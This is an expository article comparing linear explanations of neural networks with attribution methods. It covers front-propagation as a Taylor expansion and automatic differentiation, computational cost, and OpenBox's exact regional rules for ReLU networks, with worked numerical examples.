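# Extracting linear explanations from deep neural networks, compared with attribution methods

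## What it means to explain a network with a linear function

A linear explanation describes what a neural network does as a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant. Linear explanations are part of explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make the decisions of trained models understandable to people. Scientists have long preferred linear models because they are easier to understand, often accepting weaker predictions as a result, as Samek, Montavon and colleagues note in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020). A deep network usually predicts better, but nobody can learn much by reading its parameters. The image classifier ResNet has around 50 million parameters, according to Dao and Lee's *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020), and current networks are far larger.

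A linear explanation can be a linear function that holds at a single input, a list of linear rules, one for each part of the input space, or a single linear function fitted to a whole dataset. Attribution methods, such as Integrated Gradients and the Shapley-value methods, divide the credit for one output among the input's features. Comparisons between the two families, which papers often present as rivals, can easily mislead because "linear explanation" and "accurate and consistent" each have several meanings.

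### Networks, scores and gradients

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, from the input through one or more hidden layers to the output. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. For a whole layer, the weighted sums are z = W·a + b, where W is the table of weights, a the incoming numbers and b the biases. The layer's output is the activation function applied to each number in z. Two common activation functions are ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Training sets the weights and biases, which are already fixed when the explanation methods are applied.

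The running example is a network small enough to work out by hand, with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
f = 2·h1 − h2

At the input (2, 1), the two weighted sums are 2 and 1. ReLU leaves both unchanged, so f = 2·2 − 1 = 3. At (0, 0), the baseline, the sums are −1 and 0, so both hidden units output 0 and f = 0.

All the nonlinearity comes from the activation functions. Without them, two layers would give W2·(W1·x + b1) + b2, which multiplies out to (W2·W1)·x + (W2·b1 + b2), a single linear function, and adding more layers would not help. (Mathematicians would say "affine" because of the constant, but "linear" is the usual word in this literature.)

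In a classifier, the last layer produces a score for each class, which can be any real number, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With two classes, this is the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores. Even when the scores are linear functions of the input, the probabilities are not. If the score difference rises from 0 to 2, the probability goes from 0.50 to 0.88, but a further rise from 2 to 4 adds only 0.10. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, derive their linear rules for the scores and apply softmax afterwards. They also ran LIME, a method that fits a linear function around one input, on the predicted probabilities, and some of the fitted values fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

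The gradient gives, for each input feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A linear function's gradient is the same everywhere and consists of the function's coefficients. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call the gradient a "natural analog" of those coefficients for a deep network. The analogy is only partial, because a network's gradient depends on the input.

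### Coefficients and attributions

In a linear function g(x) = c + w1·x1 + … + wn·xn, raising x1 by one unit changes g by w1, whatever the starting values of x1 and the other inputs. People can understand such a model from its coefficients because its inputs do not interact. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

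Even a linear function can be hard to understand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand it, even if every weight is shown. The reader also has to know what the inputs are. Samek and colleagues use a network that predicts the strength of concrete partly from the quantity of blast furnace slag, which means little to a layman. A coefficient also depends on the unit of its input, so comparing the sizes of two coefficients makes sense only if their inputs are on a common scale.

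By contrast, Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a vector of contributions to one prediction, relative to a baseline input that stands for the absence of information (a black image, for instance). Many attribution methods satisfy completeness, which means that the contributions add up to the network's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. In the running example, complete attributions to x1 and x2 must add up to 3 − 0 = 3, but completeness does not determine how to divide the 3 between them.

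For a linear function, the natural attribution to a feature is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its baseline value. Suppose a linear model estimates rents and adds 12 euros for each square metre. For a flat of 60 square metres, the attribution to floor area is zero if the baseline flat is the same size, and 720 euros if the baseline is zero square metres. A landlord considering an extension needs the coefficient, which is 12 in both cases.

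One can turn coefficients into attributions by adding a baseline. For example, *Front-propagation Algorithm* (Viaña, 2024) extracts coefficients and then multiplies them by the input values to obtain "contributions", which amounts to choosing zero as the baseline for the extracted function. Recovering coefficients from attributions is harder, because an attribution of zero may mean either that the model ignores the feature or that the feature is at its baseline value.

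### Four objects called "the linear explanation"

The local linear function at an input x0 matches the network's output and slope there. Its formula is g(x) = f(x0) + s1·(x1 − x0,1) + … + sn·(xn − x0,n), where s1 to sn are the entries of the gradient at x0. Front-propagation computes this function in one forward pass through the network. In the body of the paper, Viaña calls the explanation local and requires a new run for every datapoint, so different datapoints can yield different functions. The abstract describes a linear function explanation "of the network", which sounds like a claim about the network as a whole.

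In a ReLU network, one linear function holds exactly throughout any region of the input space where the same hidden units stay active, because each unit behaves linearly there. This function has the same coefficients as the local linear function at points inside the region, but we also know how far it applies. Sigmoid networks have local linear functions too, but generally no such regions, because the sigmoid has no straight segment.

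The third object is the collection of regional rules for every region, which Chu and colleagues prove is mathematically equivalent to the network. They argue for using it because interpreting predictions one at a time falls far short of understanding overall behaviour. The collection is exact for every input, but for a network with about twenty hidden units it can contain hundreds of linear functions, each of which applies only in its own region.

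The last kind is the global linear function, a single function whose coefficients minimise the average squared difference from the network's outputs over a dataset. It is a type of global surrogate model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, places such models at one extreme of a scale because they are trained to reproduce predictions without considering any internal reasoning. Chu and colleagues object that there is always a gap between the interpretation of a simpler model and the mechanism of the network. The objection is fair, but the size of the gap can be measured.

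LIME does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Ribeiro and colleagues generate random variations of one input, run the network on them, and fit a linear function by least squares, giving more weight to variations close to the original. The calculation is similar to the global fit, except that it uses a different set of points. The resulting function need not match the network's output or slope at the original input. For text, its coefficients usually refer to whether a word is present, which may not be what the network takes as input.

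No linear function matches a nonlinear network everywhere. A linear function's value halfway between two inputs is always the average of its values at those inputs, and even a single ReLU unit breaks this rule. It outputs 0 at −2 and 2 at 2, but at 0 it outputs 0 instead of 1. Every linear function is off by at least 0.5 at one or more of these three points, and the one with the smallest maximum error, 0.5·x + 0.5, is off by exactly 0.5 at all three. More data or a better fitting procedure cannot remove this error. It can be avoided only if the dataset stays within one region, where the network is already linear.

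### Fidelity at one input, near it and over a dataset

Fidelity is the closeness with which an explanation reproduces the network's outputs. The definition is incomplete until one says for which inputs.

At a single input x0, the explanation g must match the network f, so that g(x0) = f(x0). Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. It is a weak test, because a constant function that returns f(x0) for every input passes it while giving every feature a coefficient of zero. Viaña calls the extracted function the network's "underlying true reasoning" because it matches the network at the chosen input and approximates it at nearby points. Nearly all the support for this claim comes from the approximation at nearby points.

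Fidelity near an input compares f and g on inputs close to it, and the result depends on the size of the neighbourhood. A linear function can match the network very well within a distance of 0.01 and badly within 1, so anyone who reports this fidelity also has to report the neighbourhood.

Over a dataset, the usual measure for a numerical output is R², the share of the variance in the network's outputs that the linear function reproduces:

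R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − mean of f)²

The sums are over the inputs in the dataset. A value of 1 means that g matches the network exactly on every input, and a value of 0 means that g does no better than always predicting the network's average output.

Ribeiro and colleagues write that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, since a feature that matters overall may not matter near a given input, and vice versa. They add that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, which is true if "global" means a close match everywhere. But if global fidelity is measured by an average such as R², the score can be high while the function is badly wrong about a small group of inputs, such as patients with a rare condition.

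All of these measures compare the explanation with the network, not with the truth, so a linear function that reproduces the network exactly, mistakes included, can get a perfect score. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* examined 312 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and found that 33 per cent used no such measure and evaluated their method with anecdotal evidence only.

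### What "consistent" can mean

Viaña calls front-propagation consistent, meaning that it has no random component, so the same network and input give the same result on every run. LIME lacks this repeatability by design, according to *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024), because each call draws a new set of neighbours. Ribeiro and colleagues had described LIME as fairly robust to this sampling noise, so there is some disagreement about how much it matters in practice. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also lists random steps in fitting and the choice of settings as sources of variation, and observes that gradient methods without sampling can avoid the randomness. Repeatability is a modest requirement, since a program that always returned zero for every coefficient would meet it.

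Chu and colleagues, by contrast, hold that similar inputs should receive similar explanations. They measure this neighbour consistency by the cosine similarity between the coefficients for an input and those for its nearest neighbour in the data. The measure equals 1 when the two sets of coefficients point in the same direction, and it ignores their size, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) count as identical. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) instead search a small neighbourhood around an input for the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input. In one case, an image classifier assigned probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307 to two nearly indistinguishable pictures of a dog, but the gradient-based explanations looked very different.

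It is unclear whether an explanation is worse for changing sharply between neighbouring inputs. If the network's slope jumps between those inputs, an explanation that reports the slope correctly has to jump too. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves robustness guarantees for several explainers, and these guarantees depend on how smooth the model is. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the answer depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging a network may want the explanation to include every artefact, while someone studying the phenomenon behind the data may want an explanation that varies less than the network does.

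Explaining a network can also mean explaining the function it computes, so that two networks computing the same function get the same explanation. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the network's parameters but not its outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues require identical attributions in such cases and call this property implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that the attribution must depend solely on the mathematical mapping from inputs to outputs. The local linear function also meets this requirement wherever the network has a well-defined slope, because the mapping determines both the output and the slope.

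Retraining a network on the same data rarely produces the same function. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) traces the resulting differences between attribution maps to factors such as data shuffling and initial weights. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) separates the effect of retraining from the randomness of the explanation method. The experiment used five networks for each of several courses, trained from different random seeds, and also varied the explanation method's seed. Retraining changed the importance scores a great deal, while changing the explanation method's seed had a much smaller effect, and almost none for two of the courses. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) reports that some biomolecules near the top or bottom of a Shapley-based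 ranking occasionally moved to the opposite end after retraining. Such results do not show that the explanation method is at fault, because faithful explanations of two different functions should differ, but they do make a single trained network a less reliable basis for conclusions about biology.

The literature on SHAP, the Shapley-based framework of Lundberg and Lee, uses "consistency" for another property. If a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same regardless of the other inputs, the attribution to that feature must not fall. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) both use the word in this sense. The property compares two models at one input and does not cover repeated runs or neighbouring inputs. Exact Shapley values provably satisfy it, but most software approximates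 them by sampling, which can return different numbers each time.

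## Building the linear function in one forward pass

Front-propagation computes the local linear function at a chosen input by working through the network layer by layer, from input to output, as in an ordinary prediction. Its inventor, Javier Viaña of the MIT Kavli Institute for Astrophysics and Space Research, named it to contrast with back-propagation, the standard training algorithm, which works from output to input. The programme of NAFIPS (2024), a North American conference on fuzzy systems, lists his talk on the algorithm. He also released the software package front-prop.

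### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm needs a trained network and one input x0, which Viaña calls the base instance. The first step is to run the network on x0 and keep the weighted sum s0 that reaches each unit. The second is to replace each activation function g with its tangent line at that sum:

q(s) = m·s + n, where m = g′(s0) and n = g(s0) − m·s0

The slope m is the derivative of the activation function at s0, and the intercept n makes the line pass through the unit's actual output. For a ReLU unit, n is 0, and m is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it is negative. For a sigmoid unit whose sum is 2, the output is 0.881, the slope is 0.105 and the intercept is 0.671.

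In the first hidden layer, each weighted sum is a linear function of the inputs, since the inputs have not yet passed through any activation function. Viaña keeps x1, x2 and so on as symbols at this stage instead of inserting their values. Substituting each unit's weighted sum into its tangent line gives another linear function of the inputs. The coefficients of these functions form a matrix with a row for each unit in the layer and a column for each input.

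Units in the next layer receive these linear functions in place of numbers. A weighted sum of linear functions is also linear, so the method repeats the same two steps, substituting the sum into the tangent line and storing the coefficients in a new matrix. At the output layer, the matrix has one row per output, so a network with ten outputs has ten linear functions at each input.

In the running example at (2, 1), the weighted sums are 2 and 1. Both are positive, so both tangent lines are q(s) = s, and the linear functions of the hidden units are x1 + x2 − 1 and x1 − x2. The output unit combines them:

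2·(x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2) = x1 + 3·x2 − 2

At (2, 1) this equals 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, the network's output. The coefficient of x1 is smaller than that of x2 because increasing x1 raises the output through the first hidden unit but lowers it through the second.

Viaña's matrices have no column for the constants, so a program has to either store them separately or calculate the final constant at the end. That constant is the network's output minus the sum of each coefficient times its input value. In the example, it is 3 − (1·2 + 3·1) = −2.

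With sigmoid units, the intercepts also affect the result. If both hidden units in the example used the sigmoid and kept their weights, the output at (2, 1) would be 1.031. The tangent lines would be 0.105·s + 0.671 and 0.197·s + 0.534, and the substitution would give approximately 0.013·x1 + 0.407·x2 + 0.597. The coefficient of x1 is close to zero because its effects through the two hidden units nearly cancel at this input.

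### The same result from a Taylor expansion

The local linear function is the network's first-order Taylor expansion at x0, and front-propagation produces exactly this function. Each tangent line matches the activation function's value and slope at the sum where they touch, and by the chain rule, slopes multiply when one function feeds into another. So if the linear functions entering a layer have the right values and slopes, the ones leaving it do too, and the same reasoning applies to each layer up to the output.

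In matrix form, the coefficients after layer k are

M_k = D_k · W_k · M_(k−1)

where W_k holds the layer's weights, D_k has the slopes m on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and M_0 is the identity matrix, since each input is a linear function of itself. The final matrix is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Viaña states plainly that the algorithm calculates "the gradient of the outputs with respect to the inputs". He also lists saliency maps among the existing alternatives and describes them as the gradient of the output with respect to the input, so the coefficients of front-propagation are the same numbers that underlie a saliency map. What front-propagation adds to them is the constant.

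Automatic differentiation is a general method for this calculation. It computes exact derivatives by applying the chain rule to each elementary operation of a program. Its forward mode computes each intermediate value together with its derivative. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, credits Wengert with essentially discovering the forward mode in 1964 and describes it in terms of dual numbers. A dual number has the form v + v̇·ε, where v is a value, v̇ is its derivative and ε is a symbol whose square is zero. Arithmetic with dual numbers therefore drops all Taylor series terms above first order.

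The running example shows the equivalence. Write the inputs as 2 + ε1 and 1 + ε2, with one symbol for each input. The hidden units then output 2 + ε1 + ε2 and 1 + ε1 − ε2, and the network outputs

2·(2 + ε1 + ε2) − (1 + ε1 − ε2) = 3 + ε1 + 3·ε2

Replacing ε1 by x1 − 2 and ε2 by x2 − 1 gives x1 + 3·x2 − 2 again. The only difference is that dual numbers measure changes from the chosen input, while Viaña's tangent lines measure everything from zero.

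Others had also used the calculation to explain networks before 2024. The package described in *NeuralSens* (2020) multiplies layer Jacobians to compute the derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs for each sample in a dataset. In 2018, Chu and colleagues derived their linear rules by substituting one layer into the next, using the slope and intercept of the straight segment of the activation function that each unit is on. For a ReLU unit, that segment is its own tangent line. Viaña's eleven references include neither the paper by Chu and colleagues nor any work devoted to automatic differentiation.

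The same formula reappeared in control engineering in *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025). Moon treats the chosen input as an "operating point", the state around which engineers approximate a nonlinear system with a linear one. He multiplies the same D and W matrices and repeats the procedure at different inputs to get what he calls a family of local linear models. His review of related work covers saliency methods, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Shapley-based approaches, but not front-propagation. Rediscovery is common in this area. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, researchers also invented back-propagation several times.

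Front-propagation therefore has the mathematical properties of a first-order Taylor expansion. This does not make the method incorrect, and those properties are well understood.

### How the error grows with distance

For a network with smooth activation functions, the difference between the network and its linear function at a point x is

f(x) − g(x) = ½ · (x − x0)ᵀ · H · (x − x0)

Here (x − x0)ᵀ is the change in the inputs written as a row, and H is the table of the network's second derivatives at some point on the line between x0 and x. If K is the largest curvature in any direction at any point on that line, the error is at most ½·K·d², where d is the distance from x0 to x. When d is small, halving it cuts the error to about a quarter.

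The sigmoid version of the running example behaves this way. Raising both inputs by 0.1 from (2, 1) produces an error of 0.003, and raising them by 0.2 produces an error of 0.012. If both inputs rise by 1, the linear function predicts an increase of 0.42 in the output, but the actual increase is only 0.20. We can't determine from the error formula alone how far the linear function is usable in a given network, because that depends on K, and front-propagation does not compute second derivatives. A ReLU network has no curvature inside a region, so the linear function is exact there, and the error begins only where a hidden unit switches on or off.

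### What one pass costs

Viaña estimates that front-propagation takes as much computation as a single inference (one ordinary run of the network), and gives this as O(ΣN_h), proportional to the number of units. This is too low for dense layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer, because even an inference needs one multiplication for every connection. Front-propagation needs more computation than an inference because each unit passes on one coefficient for every input instead of a single number.

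Chu and colleagues give formulas for counting the multiplications. One of their networks classifies images of clothing and has 784 inputs (one for each pixel), hidden layers of 8 and 2 units, and 2 outputs. Running it as far as the last hidden layer takes 784·8 + 8·2 = 6,288 multiplications, and computing the two output scores takes 4 more. The coefficients of the first hidden layer are its weights, so they need no multiplications. After that layer, each connection requires 785 multiplications, one for each of the 784 coefficients and one for the constant, so computing the linear functions takes (8·2 + 2·2)·785 = 15,700 more. Predicting and explaining together take about three and a half times as many multiplications as predicting alone.

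The method looks more efficient on this small network than it would on a larger one, because only 20 of the network's connections lie beyond the first hidden layer. If the network had two hidden layers of 100 units each and ten outputs, an inference would take 89,400 multiplications, and computing the linear functions would take more than 8.6 million, almost a hundred times as many.

A backward pass can produce the same coefficients. It starts at an output and moves towards the inputs, multiplying the same matrices in the opposite order, so each unit carries one number for every output instead of one for every input. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the work in the forward direction is the number of inputs times the number of connections after the first layer, and the work in the backward direction is the number of outputs times the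 number of connections before the last layer. The textbook recommends the forward direction when a function has more outputs than inputs and the backward direction when it has more inputs.

The table applies these counts to three networks. Its figures include finding the constants but not multiplying by the slopes of the activation functions. These multiplications are comparatively few, and ReLU units don't need them because their slope is 0 or 1.

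| Network | One inference | All linear functions, forward | All linear functions, backward | One output only, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-8-2-2 | 6,292 | 15,700 | 14,144 | 7,072 |
| 784-100-100-10 | 89,400 | 8,635,000 | 891,840 | 89,184 |
| 3-50-50-100 | 7,650 | 30,000 | 265,300 | 2,653 |

For the small clothing classifier, going forward and going backward take nearly the same amount of computation, even though it has 392 times as many inputs as outputs. For the wider classifier, going forward takes almost ten times as much computation as going backward, and explaining only the winning class by going backward takes roughly as much as one more inference. Going forward is better for the last network, which might predict a profile of 100 measurements from 3 settings. Most classifiers of images, text or customer records resemble the first two networks more than the third.

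Measured running times show the same pattern. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* reports an experiment that varied the number of variables in a physics formula, the Helmholtz free energy of a mixed fluid. With one variable, the forward mode took 1.34 times as long as evaluating the formula, and the reverse mode took 1.52 times as long. With 50 variables, the forward mode took 7.69 times as long and the reverse mode 1.96 times.

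Viaña emphasises the resemblance between front-propagation and back-propagation, but they differ in how many numbers each unit must carry. Training needs the gradient of a single number, the loss, which measures the network's error, so a backward pass can handle millions of weights with one number per unit. Front-propagation starts from many inputs, so one number per unit is not enough.

A forward pass can still use less memory, because it can discard each layer's matrix once it has computed the next. A backward pass needs the intermediate values from the whole forward run, so its memory use can grow with the number of operations. The forward pass also produces a linear function for every hidden unit. Chu and colleagues need these functions to describe the borders of their regions, and Moon uses them to rank hidden units by how strongly the input affects them. In one of his examples, a network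 with a single input set at 0.5, the two units of the first hidden layer change by 0.740 and −0.238 for each unit of change in the input, and the two units of the second layer change by 0.464 and 0.073.

Running time also depends on how many multiplications the hardware can perform at once. Graphics processors perform many in parallel, so on a small network the extra work may take hardly any longer than the prediction. Viaña reports no timings. For small networks, he is right that front-propagation requires far less computation than methods that run the network on thousands of altered inputs. A thousand inferences of the 784-8-2-2 network take about 6.3 million multiplications, compared with fewer than 16,000 for its linear functions. For the wider classifier in the table, the advantage over a thousand inferences is only about tenfold.

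### Which layers it can handle

Front-prop works on sequential feedforward models built in TensorFlow or PyTorch. The version Viaña describes accepts dense, dropout, batch normalisation and softmax layers, along with eleven activation functions, including ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and GELU. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, does nothing at prediction time. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values using numbers that are fixed at prediction time, so it is a linear step that the algorithm can include without error.

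Front-prop does not support convolutional, recurrent or attention layers. This is a limit of the package rather than the mathematics, since automatic differentiation handles any program made of differentiable operations, including those with loops and branches. TensorFlow and PyTorch have automatic differentiation built in, so their users can compute the same coefficients for models that front-prop does not accept.

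Viaña gives no formula for softmax. His derivation replaces an activation function of one number with a tangent line, but each softmax output depends on the scores of all the classes. Suppose a two-class network has scores of 2 and 0, giving the first class a probability of 0.881. That probability rises at a rate of 0.105 per unit of the first score and falls at the same rate per unit of the second. A tangent line in the first score alone would miss the effect of the second score. Handling softmax correctly requires replacing the diagonal matrix D with the full matrix of softmax derivatives. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

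The alternative is to stop at the scores, as Chu and colleagues do. Both choices give valid linear functions, but the coefficients mean different things. If the gap between the two scores grows from 2 to 6, the rate at which the probability changes with the gap drops from 0.105 to 0.0025. A linear function for the probability would then have coefficients about forty times smaller, even if the linear functions for the scores had not changed. Anyone reading the output of a program like front-prop has to know whether the coefficients are for the scores or the probability.

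### Three models and a set of scatter plots

Viaña tested the package on three trained networks. Two were classifiers, one for granting credit and one for predicting diabetes, and the third predicted temperatures. He chose two base inputs for each classifier and one for the temperature model, and plotted that model's two outputs separately.

Around each base input, he generated 1,000 points by adding Gaussian noise to every input, up to a maximum deviation that he calls the proximity threshold. He then evaluated each point with both the network and the linear function. His scatter plots show the network's output on the horizontal axis and the linear function's on the vertical axis, so perfect agreement would put every point on the diagonal. Each point's colour shows its distance from the base input. He repeated this for thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, which is the largest the software allows.

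Points close to the base input lie along the diagonal, and more distant points deviate from it. The scatter also tightens around the diagonal as the threshold shrinks. Viaña concludes that the algorithm extracts a linear function that accurately approximates the network near the base input, and reports the same trend in all the other cases he studied.

The pattern in these plots is weak evidence about the three networks, because Taylor's theorem guarantees it for any network with a well-defined slope at the base input, however curved the network is elsewhere. The plots are more useful as a check that the software computes the derivatives correctly. The theorem doesn't determine how good the approximation still is at a threshold of 0.5 or 1. A fidelity score would have helped here, but Viaña gives no R², average error or similar measure for any threshold, so readers can judge the fit only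 by eye, and for only five base inputs.

The thresholds are also difficult to compare between models, because the same threshold can allow a wider neighbourhood in a network with more inputs. If the limit applies to each input separately, as the description suggests, a threshold of 0.1 allows a Euclidean distance of up to 0.2 in a network with 4 inputs and up to 1 in a network with 100.

The abstract contrasts front-propagation with Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, but Viaña did not run either method on the three networks, so the claims of superiority are supported only by argument. No one appears to have independently evaluated front-propagation since its publication.

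### One function for each input

The abstract of Viaña's paper describes a linear explanation "of the network", but the algorithm gives a separate function for each input. In the running example, front-propagation at (2, 1) returns x1 + 3·x2 − 2, which gives x2 three times the effect of x1. At (1, 2), the second hidden unit is inactive, and front-propagation returns 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2, which gives x1 and x2 equal weight. Each function is correct at the input where it was computed, but the first would give 5 at (1, 2), where the network outputs 4. Someone who took a single result as a description of the whole network would get the relative importance of x1 and x2 wrong for part of the input space.

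The paper's introduction is similarly ambiguous. It describes distilling a network's behaviour into linear approximations that improve interpretability "without sacrificing performance". That is true if the network still makes the predictions and the linear functions only accompany them. If one of the linear functions replaced the network, its predictions would get worse with distance from the base input, as the plots show. "Single forward pass" also applies to one prediction, so a dataset of 10,000 records needs 10,000 passes.

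### Proposed uses

Viaña multiplies each coefficient by its input value to get that input's contribution, but the contributions need not add up to the network's output. In the running example at (2, 1), they are 1·2 = 2 and 3·1 = 3, which total 5, while the output is 3 because it also includes the constant −2. Viaña proposes flagging a possible bias when an input's contribution exceeds a threshold, and adding up contributions over a dataset to find the most influential inputs. The size of the constant would affect how informative both results are.

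A more original proposal by Viaña is to collect the linear functions for many inputs and cluster their coefficients, which vary from input to input. Each cluster would represent a common way the network reaches its outputs. A monitoring program could then raise an alarm when a new prediction's coefficients fit none of the clusters, and the user of a safety-critical application could trust that prediction less. Viaña did not test this idea.

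Clustering the linear coefficients to flag unusual predictions is plausible enough to test, since coefficients unlike any the network has produced before may mean that the input is unlike the training data. But using the coefficients for probabilities could easily spoil the method. They shrink towards zero as the network becomes more confident, so a clustering algorithm might group predictions by confidence instead of by the inputs they depend on. Clustering the coefficients for the scores, or only their direction, would avoid this. An evaluation would then need to check whether the flagged predictions are wrong more often than the others, and whether the method catches errors that a check for low confidence would miss.

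## Exact linear rules in ReLU networks

In a ReLU network, front-propagation returns a linear function that matches the network exactly throughout the region containing the chosen input, and the weights determine the region's boundaries. The network therefore amounts to a list of linear rules, each with a known domain, but the list is long enough to be a problem.

### One rule for each pattern of active units

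A ReLU unit multiplies its weighted sum by 1 if the sum is positive and by 0 otherwise. The ones and zeros for all the hidden units form the activation pattern. As long as the pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is a linear function of its input.

For a network with two hidden layers, let S1 and S2 be matrices with each layer's ones and zeros on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. These are the masks. The coefficients A and the intercept c of the regional rule are

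A = W3·S2·W2·S1·W1
c = b3 + W3·S2·b2 + W3·S2·W2·S1·b1

A zero in a mask removes every path through the corresponding unit. A is the product of slopes and weights that front-propagation computes, with each slope either 0 or 1. Each additional layer adds a mask and a weight matrix to the product.

At (1, 2) in the running example, the first hidden unit is active and the second is not. The mask turns the output weights (2, −1) into (2, 0). Multiplying by the hidden layer's weights gives the coefficients (2, 2), and multiplying by its biases gives the intercept −2. Repeating this for the other patterns produces the full list:

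| Active units | Region | Regional rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 | x1 + 3·x2 − 2 | (2, 1) gives 3 |
| h1 only | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2 | (1, 2) gives 4 |
| h2 only | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 > x2 | −x1 + x2 | (0.5, 0) gives −0.5 |
| neither | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 0 | (0, 0.5) gives 0 |

These four rules describe the network completely. The coefficient of x1 is 1, 2, −1 or 0 depending on the region, so no single number can express the effect of x1. Rules for neighbouring regions give the same output on the shared border but have different coefficients. The baseline (0, 0) lies on such a border, and its coefficients are zero only because, by convention, a unit whose sum is exactly zero counts as inactive.

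### Why each region is a convex polytope

Chu and colleagues prove that each region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. They start from one activation pattern and work through the layers. Each weighted sum in the first hidden layer is a linear function of the inputs, so requiring it to be positive (or not positive) limits the inputs to one side of a flat boundary. This boundary is a line for two inputs and a plane for three.

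For inputs that meet all the first layer's requirements, that layer's outputs are linear functions of the inputs. The second layer's weighted sums are then linear in the inputs too, so its requirements are also linear inequalities. The same holds for every later layer. A region of a network with N hidden ReLU units is therefore the set of inputs that satisfy N linear inequalities.

If two inputs satisfy a linear inequality, so does every point on the line segment between them, because a linear function changes at a constant rate along the segment. The region is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. So if two records have the same activation pattern, the same rule also holds for every mixture of the two. A region may extend to infinity, as all four do in the running example, and is then, strictly speaking, a polyhedron.

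The theorem covers any activation function made of k straight segments, not only ReLU. Each unit then contributes two inequalities, one for each end of its segment, and the network has at most k^N patterns.

### OpenBox

Chu and colleagues built the OpenBox method on this theorem. They require an explanation to be exact, meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent between neighbouring inputs. The full set of regional rules is exact, but it is consistent only in what they call a group-wise sense. Inputs in the same region get identical coefficients, but the coefficients of neighbouring regions can differ by any amount.

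OpenBox computes rules for the regions that contain training records rather than the full collection. It runs the network on each record and notes the activation pattern. If the pattern is new, it computes the rule and the inequalities for that region and adds them to a list. The computation therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of training records, however many regions the network has. If a later input falls in a region that is not on the list, OpenBox can add that region's rule. The list covers all the training data, but the proof of equivalence to the network applies to the full collection, not to the list.

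The inequalities help explain why an input falls under one rule and not another. In the running example, (2, 1) falls under x1 + 3·x2 − 2 because x1 + x2 is greater than 1 and x1 is greater than x2. Chu and colleagues call the coefficients in these inequalities polytope boundary features. In larger networks, many of the inequalities are redundant because others already exclude the same inputs. Removing the redundant ones leaves only the region's actual borders.

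The tests used three small classifiers. One separated 20,000 points in a plane into two classes. The other two, each trained on 8,000 images, separated ankle boots from bags and coats from pullovers. The first network had 22 hidden units, which allow at most 2^22 patterns, or about 4.2 million, but the data occupied only 266 regions. Each image classifier had 10 hidden units, which allow at most 2^10 = 1,024 patterns. The boots and bags occupied 78 regions, and the coats and pullovers occupied 23.

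Chu and colleagues attribute the low counts to strong correlations between units in different layers. Geometry also limits the counts, because four lines divide a plane into at most 11 pieces. The four units in the first hidden layer of the 22-unit network can therefore have at most 11 of the 16 possible patterns.

They also trained a version of each network with non-negative and sparse weights. These versions occupied 41, 3 and 18 regions, and their test accuracy on the images was practically unchanged. One region of the boots-and-bags network contained 7,988 of the 8,000 training images, and the other two contained nine boots and three bags. The largest region had only two borders, and their boundary features, displayed as images, showed features of an ankle boot and a bag.

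For coats and pullovers, a single region of the constrained network contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, and its rule classified 89.4 per cent of them correctly. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, reached at best 84.7 per cent on the whole training set. Chu and colleagues suggest that isolating a few awkward images made the rest easier to separate. But the 126 images outside the region are too few to explain a gap of almost five percentage points, because even if the regional rule misclassified all of them, it would still be right for 88 per cent of the dataset. A better linear classifier than their logistic regression therefore existed, and in this network one regional rule was nearly global.

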